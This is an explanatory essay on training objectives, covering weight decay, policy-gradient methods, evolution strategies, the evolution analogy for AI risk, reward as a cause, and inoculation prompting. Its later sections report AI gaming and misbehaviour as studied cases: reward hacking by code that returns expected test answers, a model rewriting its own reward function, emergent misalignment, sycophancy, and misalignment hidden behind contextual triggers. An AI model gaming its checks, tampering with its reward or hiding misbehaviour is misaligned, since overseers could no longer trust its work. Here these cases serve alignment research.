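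Under plain gradient descent, the loss doesn't change the sum of a feature's last-layer weights across the classes, because the entries of the output error p − y always sum to zero, as in 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.1. Weight decay therefore shrinks this total toward zero. An optimizer that uses signs can change the total, because the signs need not sum to zero. In this example they are +1, −1 and +1, which sum to 1. In one comparison, a measure of these totals fell by 81 per cent with Adam and an ordinary weight penalty, but rose to several times its starting value with AdamW. Both networks had almost no training error.

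### Decay that leaves the loss alone

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *cautious weight decay* to keep the original loss as the objective. It shrinks a parameter only if the optimizer's update also moves that parameter towards zero. In the example where the loss has its minimum at 12, the update at x = 10 increases x, so the decay switches off and x continues to 12.

A short calculation supports this for smooth descent. With ordinary decay, the loss changes at a rate of −‖∇L‖² − λ w·∇L, and the second term can be positive and large enough to make the loss rise. The cautious rule keeps only the parts of that term that lower the loss, so the loss never rises, and movement can end only at a stationary point. If there are many such points, training moves along them towards smaller weights until no parameter can shrink without another growing. For example, suppose the loss is zero on a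 circle of radius 1 around (3, 3). If training reaches the upper-left quarter of the circle, both weights can shrink, so it moves down to (2, 3). If it reaches the quarter nearest the origin or the one farthest away, it stays there, because moving either way along the circle would shrink one weight and grow the other.

That argument assumes exact gradients. With minibatches, noise sometimes reverses an update and switches the decay back on. If half the updates at x = 12 point downwards, the decay applies on half the steps, and x settles somewhat below 12.

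Chen and colleagues trained language models with 338 million, 986 million and 2 billion parameters, using AdamW, Lion and Muon. They tuned each optimizer with ordinary weight decay, then switched to cautious weight decay without retuning. Cautious decay gave a lower final loss on held-out text in all nine comparisons, but the gain could be small. With AdamW at 338 million parameters, the loss was 3.006 instead of 3.014.

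A separate test used a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens:

| Decay | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Ordinary | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Same amount as cautious, at random | 2.82 | 2.73 |

The last row suggests that the choice of which parameters to shrink matters, not just the amount of shrinking. But the table doesn't fit well with the idea that cautious decay does better *because* it preserves the objective. Training with no decay also preserves the objective, yet it did worse than ordinary decay, which in theory changes it. These runs stop long before convergence, so an update that would eventually converge to the wrong point can still lower the loss faster in the time available. In the 986-million-parameter model, training without decay was ahead midway but levelled off early.

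### Turning a reward into an update

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning often starts without a loss to differentiate. To improve a language model at mathematics, for example, a developer can have it write several answers to each problem and run a checking program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker provides no gradient to propagate back through the network.

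But the probability of each answer does have a slope. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and R(y) its reward. The expected reward is Σ π(y)R(y), summed over all possible answers. Since ∇π = π∇log π, its gradient is

Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The expected reward is an average over answers the model would write, so it can be estimated by sampling answers. For each sampled answer, the computer finds the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely, then multiplies that direction by the reward. Williams published this algorithm, called REINFORCE, in 1992. Each update resembles supervised training on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward.

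Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so ∇log π averages to zero. A popular method called GRPO makes use of this. It samples a group of M answers to the same question and gives each one an *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Wrong answers now become less likely instead of being ignored. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

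Training software expects a loss, so programmers write one whose gradient gives the desired update. A common *surrogate loss* is

−(1/M) Σ A_i π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)

where π_old is the probability at the time of sampling. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. With answers of equal length, the surrogate loss is therefore zero whether the model gets one answer in four right or three in four. Its gradient is generally not zero, so the model still learns.

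Answer length also affects the loss, because programs often average over tokens instead of answers. If the one right answer has 200 tokens and each of the three wrong ones has 100, the loss is about −0.35. If the right answer is the short one, the sign can flip. Later updates on the same batch move the ratios away from 1, but the loss then measures change since the answers were sampled. To find out how good the model is, an engineer has to look at the average reward.

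The reward corresponds to a thermostat's temperature reading, and the group average corresponds to its set temperature. The group average rises as the model improves, so an answer that would have had a positive advantage early in training may have almost none later.

### Which function of the success rate?

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several methods with right-or-wrong rewards each ascend the average over questions of some increasing function of p, the probability of answering a question correctly.

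REINFORCE, in its simplest form, ascends p itself. Another method, *rejection sampling*, throws away the wrong answers and averages over the right ones. This divides the update by roughly p, and ∇p/p is the gradient of log p. For GRPO, the standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), and

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

These functions differ in how much weight they give to each question:

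| Success rate p | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The figures are for very large groups. With eight answers per question and a 1 per cent success rate, most groups contain no right answer, and the first row becomes 1, 7.7 and 2.6. The objective therefore also depends on group size.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. If the model can learn to answer every question correctly, they all reach their maximum when every p is 1. The choice matters when doing better on one question means doing worse on another. Suppose one version of a model answers two questions correctly 50 and 60 per cent of the time, and another version 8 and 100 per cent. The first has the higher average success rate and the higher average of log p. But GRPO's function sums to 3.34 for the first and 3.72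 for the second, so the second is better by that measure. A developer who chose GRPO for its steadier updates would also have chosen, perhaps without noticing, to reward near-certainty on some questions even when the model does worse on others.

All these methods also need some initial successes, because no weighting of the model's samples can make a correct answer more likely if the model never produces one. The functions describe what the updates ascend, not whether a trained model values reward.

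### An update with no objective

Davis and Recht treat a whole answer as a single action. In many other tasks, such as games and robot control, a program takes a series of actions and collects rewards along the way. Researchers usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1. The true gradient of the discounted total discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the whole update for the action at step t by γᵗ. Most programs leave out the γᵗ, since it would make them learn almost nothing from the later parts of a long task.

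Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, a program makes up to two decisions. If it chooses correctly the first time, with probability p₁, it reaches the second decision. If it chooses correctly again, with probability p₂, it earns a reward of 1. A separate parameter controls each probability. The update raises p₁ in proportion to γp₂ and p₂ in proportion to p₁.

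If these pushes were the gradient of an objective, adding them up along any path between two points would give the same total, equal to the change in the objective. With γ = 0.9, raising both probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.588 if p₁ rises first, and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.552 if p₂ rises first. The totals differ, so the pushes are not the gradient of any function. The difference is proportional to 1 − γ, so it disappears if there is no discounting.

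An update without an objective could still give a sensible result, and in this example it raises both probabilities. Nota and Thomas constructed a second example in which it leads to the worst possible result. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B at both of two steps. At the first step, A earns 1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 and leads to −100. With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so A is better. With no discounting, A is better by a wide margin. But the shortened update gives the second step full weight and leaves out the rewards of 100 and −100 that follow it, so it drives p to zero.

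This second update does have an objective. With a single parameter, any smooth update is the gradient of some function, and this one is the gradient of the discounted reward with the sign reversed. An update can therefore have an objective that is not the one the designer wanted. A γ of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar cases arise with γ at 0.99 in long enough tasks.

Nota and Thomas examined eight popular algorithms. All of them omitted the factor, and only one of the original papers acknowledged it. The algorithms still work well, and Nota and Thomas leave open why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the factor as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward, which is often what researchers care about.

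The proof does not apply when γ is 1 or when a task has only one step, because the update is then a true gradient, as Nota and Thomas spelled out in an October 2026 revision of their paper. A language model that gets one reward for a complete answer is in the one-step case. An agent that takes hundreds of actions has more than one step, so whether its updates follow the gradient of an objective can depend on whether its developers set γ to 1 or to 0.99. The surrogate loss for a fixed batch still has an ordinary gradient, even if the updates from successive batches don't add up to ascent on a single function.

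## Is this feedback more literal than natural selection, and does that matter for AI risk?

Peppered moths in England were once mostly pale. When factory soot darkened the cities, birds could spot pale moths more easily, and dark ones became common. As the air got cleaner, pale moths became common again. No animal or device measures how well the population's colour matches the background, yet the population seems to correct itself whenever the two stop matching.

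A moth breeder does measure. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay on evolution and AI, works through an example in which a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 of them. Thirty-six carry two copies of a light gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. Judging by eye, the breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, every light copy leaves 45 in the next generation and every dark copy leaves 32.5, with an average of 40. These numbers are the variants' *fitness*. A variant's share p of the gene pool changes according to its fitness w and the average fitness w̄:

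p ← p × w/w̄

The light variant's share therefore rises from 60 per cent to 0.6 × 45/40, or 67.5 per cent. A variant spreads if it does better than average, so the average acts somewhat like a reference. But birds that ate the moths the breeder rejected would produce the same numbers, so we can't tell from the equation whether a breeder or birds did the selecting.

The four-part checklist distinguishes selective breeding from natural selection. A breeder looks at each moth's colour, compares it with the wanted colour and corrects the population by choosing the parents. Birds that eat wild moths do none of these things, and although biologists can later calculate a moth's fitness, w, and the population's mean fitness, w̄, nothing in the wild population computes either number. When a bird eats a moth, the same event tests the moth's camouflage and removes its genes from the population, so the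 measurement can't be separated from the correction. A breeder can inspect the moths and then leave them alone, just as a computer can calculate a gradient without applying it. By this standard, training and breeding are literal feedback and natural selection is not, even though breeding works entirely by selection.

### One outcome per moth, one slope per parameter

Training gets more information from each trial than either kind of selection does. A moth's breeding success depends on the whole animal and doesn't show which of its genes helped. A well-camouflaged moth may die of an infection before it breeds, so its useful colour genes aren't passed on. Selection can separate the effects of different genes only over many animals that carry them in different combinations. Backpropagation calculates a separate slope for every parameter from a single example.

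Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that selection on human ancestors could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation, and that all of it had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters after every batch of text. They conclude that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than selection stores in genes in a thousand generations.

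The number of slopes exaggerates the difference, though. The computer works out every slope from the current parameters and the batch, so the slopes add no information about the world beyond what is in the batch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each correct next token supplies at most about 17 bits. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. A model trained on such marks gets about as little information from each trial as a breeder does from each moth. The model's training still has an advantage, because backpropagation calculates how each parameter affected the probability of the answer.

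### Estimating a gradient from scored variations

*Evolution strategies*, a family of methods from the 1970s, do without backpropagation. The computer makes N copies of a model and adds random noise to all the parameters of each. It gives every copy a score R, then moves the original model towards the variations that scored well. Let ε be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ set the size of the variations. The estimated gradient is

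g = (1/Nσ) Σ R(w + σε_i) ε_i, summed over the N copies

To see why this works, suppose σ is small, so that

R(w + σε) ≈ R(w) + σ ε·∇R

Multiplying by ε and averaging removes the first term, because ε averages to zero. In the second term, the product of two different entries of ε averages to zero, and the square of any entry averages to 1. This leaves σ∇R, and dividing by σ gives the gradient.

The model wx with input 2 and right answer 3 shows this with two copies. At w = 0.5 the slope of the loss is −4. Raising w by 0.1 gives a loss of 1.62, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 2.42. Dividing the difference, −0.8, by the 0.2 between the two values of w gives the same slope. Widrow and Hoff had proposed measuring slopes this way, one gain at a time. Evolution strategies vary all the parameters at once, so each score mixes their effects, and averaging the scores has to separate them.

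For larger σ, the estimate is still an exact gradient on average, but of a different function. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive it as the expected score of a randomly varied model:

J(w) = E[R(w + σε)]

This average is smooth even if R jumps, so the method can use right-or-wrong marks directly. Averaging also gives evolution strategies their own effective objective, J. Written in terms of a loss, J is roughly the loss plus ½σ² times the sum of its curvatures. The method therefore favours flat regions, much as label noise does.

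Researchers in this field call the variations "mutations" and the score "fitness", but the procedure is more like gradient descent than like natural selection among the birds. A computer scores each copy, usually compares the score with the group average, as GRPO does, and then changes the parameters in a separate step. It discards all the copies and starts the next round from a single adjusted model.

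### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained every parameter of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scoring only 30 variations of the model per update. Many researchers had assumed that so few scores could not usefully guide billions of parameters. On a task that required combining given numbers to reach a target, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10 to 60.5 per cent accuracy, while GRPO reached 32.5 per cent at best with the same number of evaluations. The smallest model improved from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while GRPO barely improved it.

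Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols that scored well, unless the reward included a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models, and a trick that works at one setting of the parameters often fails at nearby ones.

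Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 variations per update. The model used only whole-number arithmetic, which makes backpropagation awkward. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional transformer trained by backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so the result shows that the method can work but not that it is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies in another case that is awkward for backpropagation, an objective that depends on how a model's direct answer relates to its separate answer about what it knows.

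Evolution strategies and GRPO can learn from the same rewards, so comparing them shows what the update rule contributes. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with each method. On the number puzzle, the two methods reached 75.1 and 74.5 per cent accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 times as far as GRPO did, and in an almost perpendicular direction.

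Most of that movement was a random walk. In a direction that doesn't affect the score, gradient descent has no slope to follow, but evolution strategies still add leftover noise at every step. With step size α, d parameters, T updates and N variations, the expected squared distance is α²dT/N. Hoy and colleagues used a step size of 0.00075, about 4 billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 variations, which gives a distance of 87. They measured 87.3.

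The extra movement may make the model lose other abilities. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies, and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the result was reversed. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had already attributed severe forgetting to the method. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that a small share of the parameter changes produced the gains, and that with suitable settings models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

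Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO improved the model's first answer more than evolution strategies did. But training with GRPO on school mathematics problems usually made the model less likely to get at least one right answer in 16 or 32 attempts, while evolution strategies raised that chance on average. Two models trained on the same reward can therefore end up with different ranges of abilities.

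### When random mutations average to gradient descent

A procedure closer to natural selection keeps or rejects each mutation whole. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed the simplest version. The computer adds a small random number with variance σ² to each parameter of a network. It keeps the mutation if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutation with probability exp(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old network.

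Take a single parameter where the loss slopes upwards to the right with slope s. Mutations of +ε and −ε are equally likely. The computer always keeps the one to the left, and keeps the one to the right with a probability of about 1 − βεs. The average movement is therefore

½[−ε + ε(1 − βεs)] = −½βε²s

Averaging over mutations of all sizes replaces ε² with σ². On average, the parameter moves as it would under gradient descent with a learning rate of ½βσ², although the program never calculates a slope. With s = −4, σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the average step is 0.0002, a fiftieth of a typical mutation. If the computer rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step is about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is.

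Whitelam and colleagues tested the stricter rule on a network with 7,489 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but averaging 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent did.

Even in this setting, the average of many runs follows gradient descent only while the runs stay close to one another or the slope changes at a constant rate between them. For example, gradient descent starting at 0.1 on the loss (x² − 2)² goes to √2. When the runs start at the same point with β = 1, mutations carry many of them over the hump at 0 to −√2, and their average ends up between the two roots, where the loss is higher. Smaller mutations don't prevent this, because they slow the downhill drift and the random wandering equally.

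These intermediate cases show that "literal feedback" and "a slope for every parameter" are separate properties:

| Process | Score | Reference | Correction | Result of each trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None computed | None stored | Unequal survival and reproduction | One outcome per organism |
| Selective breeding | The breeder's judgement | The wanted trait | Choice of parents | One judgement per animal |
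| Mutating one network | Change in loss | The present network's loss | Keeping or rejecting the mutation | One decision per mutation |
| Evolution strategies | Reward | The group average | Weighted average of variations | One number per copy |
| Gradient descent | Loss, used through its slopes | Zero slope | Subtracting the gradient | One slope per parameter |

### How real selection differs

Whitelam and colleagues assume that a network competes only with its own mutant, on a fixed loss. They say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of interacting networks, do not follow simple gradient descent. Organisms in wild populations interact constantly, and their interactions change what selection favours.

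*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* takes an example from a biology textbook. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote, which lets them kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, those that stop making the poison save energy and spread. Then the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria without it take over. Because they are vulnerable to the poison, making it becomes useful again. No fixed function can increase at every stage of such a cycle, so selection here is not maximizing one.

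Training can lack a fixed objective too. Damian and colleagues constructed a case in which minibatch noise makes training cycle forever, and many reinforcement-learning updates are not the gradient of any function. But in both cases training departs from a loss that somebody wrote down, whereas there was no such function for the bacteria.

The genome also doesn't specify a finished brain. Replying to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, which then shapes the brain during life. On this view, an animal's learning corresponds to gradient descent, and evolution corresponds to the researchers' choice of network and training method. Byrnes added that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to Pinker's view.

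Another answer compared gradient descent with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight when it detects more food and otherwise tumbles into a random new direction. This is literal feedback with a physical sensor, but the bacterium gets one reading at a time rather than the slope in every direction.

### What the wider channel is good for

The comparison matters for AI risk because a well-known argument relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception. Similarly, training an AI to produce some result may not create an AI that values it. If training is feedback in a more literal sense than natural selection is, the argument might seem weaker.

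Yudkowsky and Soares regard gradient descent and natural selection as alike in the respect that matters, since both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". They think the differences make training less likely to produce human-like values. Early humans benefited from looking like good friends. A small genome could not hold complete instructions for faking friendship, so genes for real friendship were a compact way to produce the appearance. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model, so this shortcut is less necessary.

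Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference, arguing that gradient descent's finer control should make it easier to train in good behaviour and train out bad. A breeder who wants to stop dogs biting strangers has to wait for calmer dogs to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributed to the unwanted behaviour.

A slope describes how a parameter affects the model's output on a training example. If a sincere model and a perfect imitator would give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same loss, and no correction to the outputs can favour one over the other. Because the feedback carries so much information, it gives precise control over trained behaviour, which supports the critics where developers can test for what they want. Behaviour outside the training examples depends on the starting model and on implicit regularization. The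 clearest results on implicit regularization concern sharpness and the size of weights, and they do not establish whether sincerity is the easier solution. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a plausible reason why a small genome would favour sincerity more strongly, but they do not measure the effect.

### Breeders, and a goal that evolution never had

Some critics think that selective breeding is a better analogy than natural selection. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, as breeders choose which animals to mate. People bred dogs to be good companions, and most dogs are. It would be odd to call dog breeding a failure because dogs don't try to maximise their number of descendants.

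The checklist supports this analogy because breeding has a wanted trait and somebody who checks for it. But in the moth example, half of the moths with two copies of the dark variant looked pale enough to breed, so 8 of the 80 parents passed on only dark variants. The breeder's feedback was literal, but the breeder selected for appearance rather than genes. A developer who rewards answers that look honest has the same problem. Dogs are also a limited precedent because they never became more capable than their breeders. A superintelligence with a dog's affections might prefer to replace humans with owners that suited it better.

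A more basic objection is that evolution had no goal for humans to miss. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be strange to call that optimizing for fitness. In the same way, selection produced desires for sex and children and a tendency to look after children, and most people still have all three. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, and foragers had fewer children than farmers. The essay concludes that evolution is weak evidence *for* stable values, especially if developers keep the selection criterion constant.

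The checklist supports the first part of this objection, since natural selection has no stored reference. But the contraception argument doesn't need one. It needs only an example of a process that kept whatever produced a certain result, yet built things that did not go on to pursue that result. Byrnes similarly argues that a program trained with reward R need not have R as its goal, and that anyone who finds evolution a distracting example can use another.

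The claim about constant criteria is also less reassuring than it sounds. A language model usually learns to predict text first, then to imitate good answers, then to earn rewards, so its criterion changes at least twice. Even a constant criterion can favor several traits. If every pale moth in the breeder's collection were also slow, selecting for paleness would produce slow moths too, and the breeder might not notice.

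### Reward as a cause, not an aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained on an explicit score should not be expected to pursue that score. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about buttons. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and said the same lesson applies to a loss.

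The structure of the feedback loop supports part of this argument. A network does not normally receive its loss or gradient as an input. The update rule uses them to change the network from outside. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without the room aiming at that temperature. Unlike a room, a network may contain processes that pursue goals, but we can't infer those goals just from the fact that a loss shaped the processes.

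A common reply is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward, so it should favour models that want reward. Turner answered that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have produced organisms that want genetic fitness, and it didn't. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot gets its reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward.

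The essay itself raises a good counterargument. If a model trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, but all of them involve reward. Every task could therefore also strengthen a general habit of seeking reward. Turner replied that the same training also favours simply doing each task.

Other critics pointed to *reward hacking*, in which models score well in unintended ways, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. In a later essay on the website TurnTrout, Turner replied that such a model is exploiting a badly specified task, which is different from valuing the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner acknowledged that researchers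 cannot reliably tell the two motives apart, since they can produce the same behaviour. Code that only passes its tests is harmful whatever the motive.

Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, which assumed that a model would not know about reward until late in training, after other goals had formed. But language models encounter text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unprompted. The prediction would fail if a model trained in the standard way tried to influence its reward signal, and more than 70 per cent of the time chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

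### Same answers, different dispositions

If the target answers alone determined what a model became, changing the instructions that came with them should make little difference. *Inoculation prompting*, which two research groups described in October 2025, tests this. The researchers leave the answers in the training data unchanged but add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait the answers show. After training, they remove the instruction and check whether the model has the trait.

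Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

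Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. This could work through the output error, p − y. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the error for that word shrinks from −0.99 to −0.05, leaving little to correct. The instruction does not make capitals more likely, so the error still pushes the model from "hola" towards "HOLA".

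The same method also works on *emergent misalignment*, a more worrying effect in which models trained to write insecure code often become malicious in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the models were far less malicious afterwards, although they still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such effect.

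Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on code that passed one visible test by returning a fixed answer. When the training prompts asked for such code, the model later wrote more correct solutions and fewer fake ones. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a fake. In most of their experiments, the instructions that most strongly brought out a behaviour before training also reduced it most when used in training. But the method could be fragile, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to flatter users much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

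The error-signal account fits most but not all of this evidence. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the method did poorly when the instruction failed to bring out the trait, for instance in models that refuse to write hate speech even when asked. But the method worked on the coding model used by Wichers and colleagues, even though that model never produced fake solutions in response to the instructions before training. The instructions may have made fake solutions more likely, but still too rare to appear, or some other mechanism may have contributed.

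The loss depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so adding an instruction changes the loss as a function of the parameters. The different dispositions therefore did not come from the same loss. The experiments show that the target answers alone do not determine what a model learns from them. This supports Turner's view of training signals as causes. It also gives developers a way to use the error loop, by choosing which traits produce an error.

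Reinforcement learning is a less controlled test because the instruction also changes which answers the model tries. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that rewarding a model for hacks made it more misaligned in other situations, and that inoculation prompting reduced this effect. Training the model beforehand on documents meant to change its beliefs about hacking did not reduce it, even though tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended beliefs.

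But removing the instruction may not remove the trait. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it malicious, although that sentence was not in its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes such behaviour as hidden behind contextual triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word to mark the training situation as a kind of quarantine, and every later prompt that hinted at quarantine increased misalignment. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts would underestimate how much of the unwanted behaviour it had learned.
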